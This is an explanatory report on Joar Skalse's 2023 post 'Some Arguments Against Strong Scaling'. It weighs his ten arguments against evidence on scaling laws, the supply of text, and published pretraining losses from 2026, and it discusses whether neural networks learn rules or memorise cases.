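# Joar Skalse's "Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling" and the case for doubting that scaled language models lead to AGI

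## The post and the view it argues against

Joar Skalse's *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* (2023) is a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many AI safety researchers publish. It gives ten reasons to doubt that enlarging language models will produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every "token" (a word or word fragment) that might come next. Developers pretrain the network on a very large body of text, repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the true next token gets a higher probability. In the years before the post, OpenAI and other companies had found that models predicted text steadily better as they were made bigger and trained with more text and computation. As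 prediction improved, the models also gained abilities that nobody had programmed, such as translation and simple arithmetic.

Skalse published the post on 13 January 2023, according to his LessWrong author page, *Joar Skalse*, about six weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He was then a doctoral student in computer science at Oxford, and during his doctorate he belonged to the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that has since closed. He is now a postdoctoral researcher in technical AI safety, and King's College London's staff page, *Joar Skalse*, lists learning theory and symbolic AI (AI that reasons with explicit logical rules) among his interests. Several of the post's ten arguments come from those two fields.

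Skalse wrote the post for the AI safety community. Some of its members had come to expect AGI within ten years and had planned their research accordingly, and his impression was that few of them knew the arguments for longer timelines. He therefore collected as many of those arguments as he could. He warned at the start that the collection was not balanced and did not present his own view. When a commenter complained of one-sided scepticism, he agreed that the post was one-sided and said that this was its purpose. He did not predict that scaling would fail. At the end of the post, he wrote that he did not think any of the arguments strongly refuted either scaling or short timelines, and that he was very uncertain, with a decent amount of probability on both short and long timelines.

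### What counts as scaling

Skalse argues against a view he calls "scaling is all you need," which this report calls the strong scaling hypothesis. On this view, people can reach AGI more or less by enlarging existing methods, with more parameters, training data and training steps. The narrowest version covers only transformers, the network design behind nearly all large language models. Skalse means his arguments to apply more broadly, to any large neural network that predicts the next token, even if it needs a somewhat different architecture or some extra component.

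How wide this is became clear in the comments. One reader thought the whole question out of date, since the leading companies were no longer just enlarging language models. The step from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to InstructGPT and ChatGPT had come from well-chosen data and from what users' conversations revealed about the model's errors, and hardly at all from size. DeepMind, meanwhile, had Gato, a model that combined language with other kinds of task. The numbers for InstructGPT bear the reader out. A version with 1.3 billion parameters performed as well as the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, according to *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a short note on the MIT Media Lab's alumni site. (The measure was which answers human raters preferred, which rewards following an instruction as well as knowing things.)

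Skalse did not dispute the gains, but replied that he would count InstructGPT, ChatGPT and Gato as big transformers with "some comparably minor things added on top", and so as instances of the hypothesis. The commenter answered that technically minor additions can still greatly increase ability. Skalse agreed, and said that the lesson had been "proven quite conclusively". He wanted to know whether the field could get close to AGI without new theoretical breakthroughs, or whether unforeseen ones would change its direction a few more times first.

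On Skalse's definition, adding human feedback or some later stage of training doesn't count against the hypothesis. The sceptics are right only if AGI turns out to need an idea that nobody had when he wrote the post. If the hypothesis had been about size alone, ChatGPT's use of human feedback would already have refuted it, and his ten arguments would have been unnecessary.

The line between a minor addition and a breakthrough is blurry, and Skalse gives no rule for drawing it, though he does give one example. Language models could not keep learning after training without losing what they already knew. He thought the solution "might not be that complicated" but would probably require a new insight. By that standard, a simple trick could count as a breakthrough, while a vast engineering effort using known methods would not.

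### The argument for scaling, and why it fails as stated

Skalse sets out the usual case for the hypothesis as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Next-token prediction is "AI-complete": a system that solved it could solve every other AI problem as well.
2. Language models get smoothly better at next-token prediction as parameters, training time and data grow, and the level towards which they are heading is at least human level.

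Therefore, if developers keep scaling, models will reach human level at next-token prediction, and with it AGI.

The support for premise 1 rests on question answering. Many researchers believe that answering questions as well as a person does is AI-complete, and anyone can turn a question into a prediction task by writing it down and asking what text comes next. A commenter doubted that question answering is AI-complete, arguing that language carries less of human thought than people suppose. The commenter's example was the difficulty of describing a face in words well enough for a system with no vision to produce the picture. Skalse replied that one could dictate the image as a grid of flat colours and have the painter work from that. He was inclined to keep the premise, though he did not hold it strongly.

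The phrase "human level" is the more serious problem. Skalse points out that GPT-3 was already better than people at next-token prediction, as were the much weaker GPT-2 and GPT-1. None of them was an AGI or answered questions as well as a person, so human-level prediction cannot be enough for AGI.

The best evidence for this comes from *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022). In its first experiment, 60 people worked through random passages of web text, guessing the most likely next token and seeing the right answer after each guess. Some were staff and advisers of the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, and the rest were paid volunteers from a Facebook group. They got 29% of their 18,530 guesses right. GPT-3 got 56% right on the same text, and even GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, beat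 every participant. Practice did not help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took around five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

A single best guess is not quite what training rewards, however. Training lowers the model's loss, L, the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true next token. Perplexity is 2 to the power L, and a perplexity of 20 means roughly that the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Nobody can write down a probability for each of some 50,000 tokens, so for the second experiment the team had to get at human perplexity indirectly. They showed players the opening of a text with two candidate tokens, one the true continuation and the other a suggestion from the small model GPT-2-small, and asked how likely each was to be the real one. An answer gives the ratio r(x, y) = h(x)/h(y), where h is the player's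 probability for a token, y is the true token and x the alternative. Since the probabilities of all tokens add up to one,

h(y) = 1 / Σₓ r(x, y),

so the ratios are enough to recover the probability of the true token. To avoid asking for 50,000 ratios, the team took only the alternatives that GPT-2-small proposed, about ten for each text, and corrected for how often it would propose each:

h(y) ≈ 1 / [ (1/n) Σ r(x, y)/g(x) ],

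where g(x) is GPT-2-small's probability for x and n the number of alternatives. With 54 people and 1,640 comparisons, the estimate of human perplexity came out higher, and so worse, than that of the small models.

Shlegeris and colleagues list several weaknesses in the contest. The players did not know how the models' vocabulary splits words, and the gap in the first experiment shrank considerably when the team counted only tokens that were whole words. The second experiment assumes that all players share one set of probabilities. Its scoring also penalizes players who are bad at expressing hunches as probabilities, and some found it hard to follow. Five hours of practice is very little, whereas people who call a Go program superhuman are comparing it with professionals who have played for years. Shlegeris and colleagues accept that some people might, with enough practice, beat models the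 size of GPT-2-small or GPT-Neo-1.3B, but think it very unlikely that even the best could beat much larger ones. Skalse's remark about GPT-1 is therefore less well supported than his remark about GPT-3, but his argument depends only on the one about GPT-3.

A commenter on Skalse's post raised a different worry, that people are probably much better at implicit prediction than at naming the next word on request. Oh and Linzen partly answer this in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2026) with evidence from reading speed. People read predictable words faster, so the time they spend on each word measures their expectations without relying on conscious guessing. Until about 2022, models that predicted text better also matched human reading times better, but then the relationship reversed. The words of a text are now far more predictable to newer models than to readers.

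Oh and Linzen attribute this mainly to memory. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 was trained on up to 15 trillion, and models can retain long passages word for word. A model can predict "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", which many readers could not do. Models also keep the whole of a long text available at once, so they can easily predict a name that reappears after thousands of words. They call the existing evidence for the memory explanation observational and preliminary, but the explanation is consistent with the other findings. If much of the models' lead comes from memorizing more facts and retaining more text, they could overtake people at prediction while still reasoning worse. Shlegeris and colleagues add that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, whereas a predictor has to weigh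 all the plausible ones, including differences of wording that no reader cares about.

### Two repairs

Skalse offers proponents two ways to repair the argument, which he numbers as premises 3 and 4. Both replace human-level prediction with prediction at the limit of what scaling can reach. Under premise 3, a model near that limit would inevitably have developed internal circuits for all or most of the tasks that make up intelligent behaviour, though somebody might still have to extract those circuits and build an agent from them. Under premise 4, the limit is so high that no extraction is necessary, because the model would solve a problem by continuing a text that states it.

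Premise 4 is easier to test, because a model that fails when prompted is evidence against it, unless the model was still too small. Such failures don't refute premise 3, because its defender can always reply that the model has the ability and nobody has found how to bring it out yet. InstructGPT gives that reply some support, since a modest amount of further training made an existing network far more useful. Premise 3 is "much murkier", as Skalse says, but it is also the version that best fits what companies went on to do.

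The fullest statement of the proponents' case is *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), which predates the post. In it, the independent writer Gwern responded to GPT-3 by arguing that intelligence may be nothing more than simple learning units trained on varied experience at enormous scale. GPT-3 was 117 times larger than GPT-2, and its gains showed no sign of levelling off. It could also learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, an ability its makers had not designed in.

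To explain why prediction should lead to understanding, Gwern follows a model through its training, with the loss measured in bits per character. A model that guesses blindly has a loss of 8 bits. Learning which letters are common brings that down to about 5, and learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4. Learning associations between words ("Jefferson" makes "Washington" more likely) brings it below 3, and at around 2 the sentences begin to make sense. Further gains are tiny and hard to achieve. A model that always matches "she" to "Janelle" beats one that picks the pronoun at random by less than 0.02 bits per character, though any human reader would notice the difference. Gwern writes that "the last bits are deepest", because the errors that remain are about things like whether ice cream melts or freezes in a freezer, whether a character who died ten sentences ago is still dead, and who at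 a dinner party is scheming against whom.

Gwern argues for premise 3 by explaining why a network would not keep improving its predictions by memorising alone. In Gwern's account, a large network contains many competing partial solutions. For predicting sums, the simplest at first is a table of remembered answers, but no table can hold all the arithmetic on the internet, so with enough data the simplest solution is to do the arithmetic. Gwern also argues for something like premise 4, since a model that predicted every text as well as a person could, by definition, take over any job that consists of writing text.

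Gwern puts human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and treats it as a level models have yet to reach, which is hard to reconcile with the results of Shlegeris and colleagues. The two figures come from different tests on different text, so they do not directly contradict each other. Still, if the players in those experiments were even roughly typical, a model passes human level early, before it has learned most of the difficult material. Gwern could still be right about what the last bits contain, but nobody could then say at what loss a model should have gained the understanding.

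Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) make a similar complaint in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* They separate a weak hypothesis, that loss falls along a predictable curve as computation grows, from a strong one, that new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as loss falls. They argue that evidence could refute the weak hypothesis but not the strong one, because defenders of the strong one never say in advance which abilities will appear or when. (Gwern uses "weak" differently, for DeepMind's view that researchers must first invent the right algorithms piece by piece and then scale them up.) The complaint applies less to the version Skalse argues against, because it predicts systems that can do original scientific research and form long-range plans on their own, and one can check whether a given model does.

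Gwern had also doubted the reasoning, writing that it "never struck me as convincing". It felt like a magic trick, because many methods can solve every problem in theory but would need a computer bigger than the universe to do it. Training might need more text than exists, or models might keep learning surface facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3's results, rather than the theory, changed Gwern's mind. Several of Skalse's arguments develop these same doubts at greater length and address people who no longer had them.

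### The ten arguments

Skalse groups them by target. Arguments 1 to 3 urge caution about any forecast of AI progress, 4 to 6 attack the case for scaling, and 7 to 10 attack the hypothesis itself. In brief, as he put them in 2023:

1. **Pessimistic meta-induction.** People have a poor record of predicting which AI problems are hard and which abilities depend on which.
2. **Language invites mind projection.** People credit anything that produces fluent language with more intelligence than it has.
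3. **The fallacy of the successful first step.** A technique that solves a limited version of a task often cannot solve the full version.
4. **Scaling is not all you need.** A giant lookup table would also predict text perfectly in the end, so the case needs practical amounts of data and computation.
5. **Things scale until they don't.** A ladder gets higher with every rung, and nobody will reach the moon on one.
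6. **Word prediction is not intelligence.** Producing text that would be unsurprising on the internet is a different task from doing research or making plans.
7. **The language of thought.** Reasoning needs mental representations that combine like the parts of a sentence, and neural networks seem not to use them.
8. **Programs versus circuits.** Intelligence needs operations on variables, as in a program, and most neural networks are more like fixed circuits.
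9. **Generalisation versus memorisation.** Language models may lean on remembered cases that fail them on unfamiliar inputs.
10. **Catastrophic forgetting.** Language models cannot store new long-term knowledge after training, and training them continuously makes them lose the old.

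## Whether scaling pays off before data and money run out

In *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, Skalse supports his third argument, about successful first steps, with examples from the history of AI. Decision trees, which sort examples by asking a branching series of simple questions, correctly label 45% of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, but nobody can get them to 99%. Alpha-beta search looks ahead through possible moves in a game and skips those that cannot affect its choice. With clever rules of thumb added, it beats any human at chess, but the same method fails at Go. Skalse has the impression that most approaches that reach one level of performance cannot reach the next. If so, GPT-3's passable essays are weak evidence about how far its method can go.

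Skalse's third and fourth arguments are consistent once cost is considered, though they seem to contradict each other. In the fourth, he counts decision trees among the methods that would eventually reach any level of performance, given enough data and parameters, but no one could afford to get a decision tree to 99%.

Skalse's main example is a lookup table. It stores every passage in its training data and what followed it, outputs the most common continuation when the passage recurs, and guesses at random when a passage is new. With unlimited data, its loss would fall to the level set by the unpredictability of text. The usual argument for scaling therefore applies to the lookup table just as well as to a language model.

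Some rough numbers show why nobody will build AGI this way. At a perplexity of 10, or about ten plausible tokens at each step, there are about 10⁵⁰ plausible passages of fifty tokens, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. A large training set has some 2 × 10¹³ tokens, and so at most that many different passages. The table has seen about one plausible passage in every 5 × 10³⁶. It can cover runs of about 13 tokens, since there are only 10¹³ of those, and ten times more data would stretch that to 14. (Real passages are not equally likely, so the table would do better than this on stock phrases.)

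Proponents therefore have to show that language models get good enough at a practical cost, which Skalse thought was unclear in 2023. That depends on how fast a method improves, but proponents usually discuss only how good it eventually becomes.

Skalse's fifth argument is that even a good rate of return doesn't guarantee success. The height of his ladder grows in direct proportion to the material, a far better return than any language model gives. His other example is the plan to build AI by writing down more and more facts as logical statements. He offers no particular reason to think that language models are close to a limit of this kind. The argument is a reason to be careful about extending a trend line, but without evidence about costs it doesn't count for much either way.

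### What ten times more data buys

The standard formula for those costs comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 models of different sizes for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They fitted the loss, L, as

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for a finite model and the third the penalty for finite data. A and B set how large the penalties are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. They describe one family of models from 2022, and current models will have others. The loss here uses natural logarithms, so perplexity is e to the power L.

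Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built on these findings, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. With ten times as much data, the last term (the data term) shrinks to 10⁻⁰·²⁸ of its former size, about 52%, and the loss falls to 1.86. Perplexity falls from about 6.9 to 6.4. Each halving of the data term takes roughly twelve times as much text.

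The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that curves like these, though smooth, are evidence of poor scaling. OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws are straight lines on logarithmic axes, so a reader can easily miss that halving the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times more computation. Ord defines accuracy as the reciprocal of the loss and finds that the computation required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the data as the 11th and the parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists rarely meet exponents above 3 and would seldom call a problem with exponents this large tractable. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times more computation than the model before, and Ord remarks that in any other field people would take this as a sign that things were going badly.

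However, the exponent of 20 depends heavily on using 1/L as the measure of quality. If the lowest achievable loss is 1.69, a perfect predictor would be only 15% more "accurate" than Chinchilla by that measure. The difference between them is the last 0.25 of loss, where Gwern's argument about the deepest bits places the difficult material. Ord's diminishing returns are real, but they are in prediction, and nobody has a formula that converts prediction into usefulness.

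Ord accepts that the value of AI may grow much faster than its accuracy, and he uses this to explain why companies scaled anyway. In 2020, they could afford training runs thousands of times larger than any so far, and the resulting technology might replace more than half of all human labour. If each generation of models earns enough to pay for the next, a company can keep scaling until it runs short of something other than money, such as chips, electricity or text. Before then, AI might also become able to improve its own algorithms. So a method that scales badly by the standards of computer science can still lead to AGI before resources run out.

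### The supply of text

Skalse worried most about a shortage of text, writing that developers were "not far from using literally all text data in existence". This was an overstatement. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Chinchilla had been trained on less than half a percent of that. They forecast that training sets would reach the size of the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. Two years earlier, they had expected high-quality text to run out before 2026.

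By the formula above, going from 20 trillion tokens to all 300 trillion would lower the data penalty only from about 0.08 to 0.04, though this stretches the formula well beyond the data behind it. A developer who ran out of new text would therefore miss a modest gain, and there are partial substitutes. Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that training on the same text up to four times helps a model almost as much as new text. Companies also have models write training material, but this is useful only if something filters out the mistakes.

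Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks text is the wrong training material, however much of it there is. He compares a training set of 3 × 10¹³ tokens, at three bytes each, with what a four-year-old has seen. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the two million fibres of the optic nerves each carry about one byte per second. Both totals come to around 10¹⁴ bytes. In LeCun's view, a small child has already taken in as much data as the largest language model, from a source much richer in information about the physical world.

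Bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn, though. Most of what the eye takes in is nearly identical to what it took in a moment before, while text is already a summary of what people found worth recording. Children born blind also learn to reason, without any of the visual data in the calculation. The comparison is more convincing as an argument about learning to move and handle objects. Ord draws nearly the opposite lesson from human learning. He argues that because people need far less data than the internet contains, a more efficient method must exist. The next section covers whether neural networks lack the right built-in tendencies for this.

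### Prediction and ability come apart

Until November 2026, outsiders had to guess how much better the leading companies' models were getting at prediction. Then Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He proposed loss as a basis for shared limits on the pace of development. OpenAI measured the losses of its base models, before any later training, on a fixed sample of its own code. Twelve days later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He praises the openness but argues that loss misses too much to serve as a limit by itself.

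Kaplan's best evidence is a set of OpenAI models. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 gives their numbers in its account of the post, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The scores come from Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
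| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI made o1 and o3 by adding reinforcement learning, in which a model writes out long chains of reasoning and is rewarded for correct results. They scored 15 and 22 points higher than GPT-4o, respectively, with practically no change in loss. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI relied on size instead. It predicted text better than any of the others but gained only 10 points over GPT-4o. Anthropic's scores also improved without a change in loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. That loss was measured on Anthropic's own test, so it is not comparable with OpenAI's.

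The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from what the company did after pretraining.

A wider comparison by Epoch AI supports the same conclusion. The best reasoning models had gained 14 index points a year since the first appeared in September 2024, against 6 for the best models without reasoning. The two rates cover partly different periods, because the record for models without reasoning ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. They also do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because, as Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out, companies began to use more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more computation per answer within the same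 few months. Progress did not speed up on an index built from one coding benchmark, WeirdML V2, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. This may be because recent reinforcement learning had not focused on working under such restrictions.

Ivanov tries to separate the causes in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He predicted the index scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models from their base models' loss and their release dates. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half of the best open models' overall gain of 13.3 points a year. The uncertainty range for that share is 35% to 75%, and Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies' closed models. It suggests a more even split than OpenAI's history does, with better prediction still responsible for roughly half of the gains.

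### The steeper curve of 2026

Prediction then began to improve much faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, and an unreleased model 0.732. According to 机器之心, the loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.279 in early 2025 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an internal model of November 2026.

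The size of the jump is uncertain. Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. Ord also objects that newer models train on more code, which would make them look better on a test made of code. Ivanov's results weaken that objection, because he got much the same answer with web text as with code, though only for open models. Anthropic's separate curve also bends downwards in 2026, so the bend is unlikely to be purely an artefact.

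This evidence is the hardest so far to reconcile with argument 5. From 2023 to 2025, a sceptic could reasonably have said that pre-training had plateaued, but would have been wrong within a year. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) also reads the figures as showing continued progress, but he rightly wants to see them plotted against computation. A scaling law relates loss to resources, whereas these charts plot loss against dates, so the decline could come from larger training runs or from better methods.

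The abilities that came with the lower losses are easier to see. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, Pachocki matches each loss to what models could do. At about 0.99 (GPT-3.5), they conversed fluently, and at about 0.91 (GPT-4), they could reason effectively in written steps. Below 0.8, they became transformative in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics, and at around 0.76, they solved one long-standing open problem after another. Pachocki adds that nobody knows the floor for such text, the E of the formula, and that small reductions near the floor may bring large gains in intelligence. Gwern made a similar argument in 2020. But Pachocki matched the abilities to the losses afterwards, and Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

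### Computation or better methods

Kaplan answers Raschka's question by attributing most of the growth in capabilities in recent years to better algorithms. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, including some that advanced the frontier. Ord estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore used less than five times as much computation as GPT-4, whereas each of the two previous steps in the GPT series had taken 70 times more. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run.

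The claim covers only most of the models, and a commenter in the thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the largest ones may well have used more computation. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so other companies may have relied more on size. Kaplan also still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Money still matters, but it no longer goes mainly into making one training run as large as possible.

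Outside estimates of algorithmic progress vary. Ord cites an Epoch AI estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimate a gain of about sixfold a year. Over three years, the lower rate equals the effect of using 27 times as much computation, and the higher rate about 216 times as much. Both are far more than the fivefold increase in computation from GPT-4 to most of the Claude models of 2026.

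Ord objects that such gains only reduce the computation needed by a constant factor and don't change how steeply loss falls as computation grows. Gundlach and colleagues found an exception in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). When they removed innovations one at a time from small models, they could explain only a small fraction of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023. Most of the rest came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, with transformers. The transformer's loss falls more steeply as computation grows, so its advantage, slight in small models, grows very large with scale. Many of the other innovations did behave as Ord describes.

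This makes it hard to tell how much progress comes from better algorithms and how much from scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the problem with invented numbers. A new design might save 10% of the computation in a small run and 75% in a run 100,000 times larger. If a company discovers the design and then scales up, the saving looks like algorithmic progress, although most of it depends on the extra computation. Davidson expects the distortion to be small when companies compare each model with one from a few months before, as he guesses they do. Over a decade it can be very large, and some of the progress attributed to better methods is then due to scale.

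This evidence counts against strict scaling, the view that size alone is enough. In Kaplan's comparison, models that combined smaller changes in loss with more reinforcement learning outperformed the one model that relied on size, and the rapid progress of 2026 did not need vastly larger runs. Skalse's broader version fits the evidence much better. Reinforcement learning was an established technique in 2023, and applying it to a pretrained transformer resembles the step from GPT-3 to InstructGPT, which he counted as a minor addition. Pachocki describes the later techniques as mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor, which is almost exactly premise 3 of the repaired argument.

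It is harder to tell whether the pretraining gains of 2026 support the broad hypothesis. That depends on whether they came from refining known methods or from a new idea, and the companies have published the losses but kept the methods secret.

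## Whether neural networks learn rules or memorise cases

A model's loss can fall because the model has found the rule behind a set of cases or because it has stored more of the cases, and the loss alone doesn't show which. The seventh, eighth and ninth arguments in *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* concern this difference. Skalse illustrates it with a child who does well on an arithmetic test by remembering that anything times 0 is 0, that anything times 1 stays the same, and that a single digit times 11 is that digit written twice. The child still cannot multiply 23 by 47. Skalse's rough definition is that a system understands a problem if it gives approximately right answers for any input, and has memorised it if its answers are right only for inputs like those in training.

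Many rules fit any finite set of examples, so every learner needs an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some of those rules over others. In the comments, Skalse restated his case in these terms, saying that language models would need a sufficiently good inductive bias to reach AGI and that he was not convinced they have one.

### The language of thought

The seventh argument comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who made it about the human mind. Anything that plans and reasons has to represent facts in some form, and Fodor inferred the form from two features of thought, productivity and systematicity. Thought is productive because people can form new thoughts, such as that there are no elephants on Jupiter, with no obvious limit, so the mind cannot store them all in advance. Thought is systematic because anyone who can think of a blue block on a red block can also think of a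 red block on a blue one. If each thought were stored separately, a mind could easily have the first and lack the second.

Both features make sense if the mind builds thoughts from reusable parts and a thought's meaning depends on its parts and their arrangement. A person who can think "on(blue, red)" can then form the second thought by swapping the two colours. Fodor called this system a language of thought, though he did not mean that people think in English or any other spoken language.

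An argument against scaling also needs the premise that neural networks do not represent things in this way. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn defended this premise for the networks of their day in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Skalse's post reports the premise without arguing for it, but he supported it in the comments by saying that networks seem more likely to arrange things in a continuous space, where similar things lie close together. He found the argument persuasive and kept returning to it, but its conclusion also seemed suspiciously strong to him.

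One commenter pointed out that digital computers run on continuous electrical currents, so a continuous medium can represent discrete symbols. Skalse agreed. He doubted only that training would produce such symbols without examples of nearly every case, and needing that many examples would defeat the purpose of having symbols.

### Programs, circuits and copying

The eighth argument restates the same worry in computer science terms. A program for reversing words can handle a word of any length because it refers to "the next letter", whichever letter that is. A fixed circuit for reversing five-letter words has a separate wire for each letter, so it cannot handle a sixth. Skalse thought that most neural networks resembled circuits, though he had heard people say that transformers were starting to overcome this limitation.

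Skalse contrasts neural networks with inductive logic programming, which searches for a short program that reproduces every example it receives. Given a few pairs such as "Ada Lovelace" and "Lovelace, A.", such a system can find the rule (last word, comma, first initial) and apply it to any other name. Skalse says that about five examples might be enough, and compares the method to the auto-complete feature in Microsoft Excel. A commenter replied that these systems generalise well because they consider so few hypotheses, and that the real world is too messy to fit any of them. Skalse attributed their success to a stronger preference for simple programs, but accepted that the search requires too much computation on large problems.

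His best example of a bad inductive bias is a fully connected network, in which every unit feeds into every unit of the next layer. The network is trained to copy binary numbers, using only odd ones. Odd binary numbers all end in 1, so two rules fit the training data perfectly: copy every bit, or copy all but the last and always write 1 there.

In the simplest version, with a single layer, it is possible to work out which rule wins. The last output is

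y = σ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where the x's are the input bits, the w's are weights, b is a constant and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. The network can express the right rule easily. With wₙ = 10, b = −5 and the other weights at zero, y is close to 1 when the last bit is 1 and close to 0 when it is 0. Training, however, works by gradient descent, which nudges each number in whatever direction reduces the error. Here the nudge to each weight wᵢ is proportional to (1 − y)xᵢ, and the nudge to b is proportional to (1 − y). Neither is ever negative, because the right answer is always 1. If everything starts at zero, b ends up positive and no weight ends up below zero, so the network also writes a 1 at the end of every even number. It copies 6 (110) as 7 (111), and further training on odd numbers only makes it more confident.

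The psychologist Gary Marcus used nearly the same example in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) and has been the best-known advocate of this criticism since. Skalse concludes that a network may be able to express a function but never learn it from reasonable examples.

A convolutional network avoids this problem because it applies one small set of weights at every position. If its window is one bit wide, it trains on both 0s and 1s from the other positions, so it learns to copy each bit and applies the same rule to the last one. As Skalse points out, a large enough fully connected network could do anything a convolutional one does, but training will not lead it to the same solution. Transformers also reuse their weights at every position in a text, so the failure of a fully connected network is weak evidence that they would fail too.

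### Would the arguments apply to people?

The longest exchange under the post began when a commenter objected that most of the later arguments would also show that people are not generally intelligent. The commenter asked what lets a brain represent programs that a neural network cannot, and argued that if matrix multiplications look too continuous for combinable symbols, so does the firing of neurons. The commenter gave no weight to arguments that would lead to false conclusions about humans.

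Skalse answered that a brain is not a blank system trained by gradient descent. Some part of it might be hard-wired to use a language of thought, while gradient descent might be very unlikely to produce one. If both are true, the argument would apply to neural networks but not to people. He said that what matters is how the units end up connected, and a network's design and training method determine that.

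Skalse and the commenter had a similar disagreement about mazes. GPT-3 could play decent chess but failed at verbally described mazes with as few as about five states. Skalse took this as a sign that it had absorbed many chess games and had not learned to search through possible moves in general. He thought the question was still open, because researchers could edit a language model so that it consistently placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, which suggested some real understanding of facts. The commenter replied that Skalse could presumably play chess but not fold a protein, even with the rules explained to him. Skalse saw no reason why he couldn't, if the number of possibilities was about as large as in chess. The commenter then asked about navigating ten-dimensional space. Skalse said he could do it, though with more difficulty, and that this showed he could transfer what he knew.

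The objection succeeds against arguments 7 and 8 as the post states them, because every reason the post gives for the disputed premise also applies to neurons. Skalse's reply repairs the logic, but it shows only that brains and networks *could* differ in the relevant way. Whether they do has to be tested experimentally. The reply also leaves out that pretraining has already shaped a language model by the time it meets a new problem, perhaps as evolution shaped the brain. The bias that matters for AGI is the one the model has after pretraining.

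Skalse also imagined training an enormous random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on all of GPT-3's data. He thought it would probably write impressive text and keep improving with more data, but that few people would expect AGI from it. Thinking of language models this way made long timelines seem plausible to him, since the models might be a massive collection of rules of thumb that produce human-like text without reasoning. He cited a study that scrambled word order as partial support. The commenter was not persuaded, arguing that even a model that sees "= 32 44 +" has to add and subtract to make its best guesses at the missing number (76, 12 and −12).

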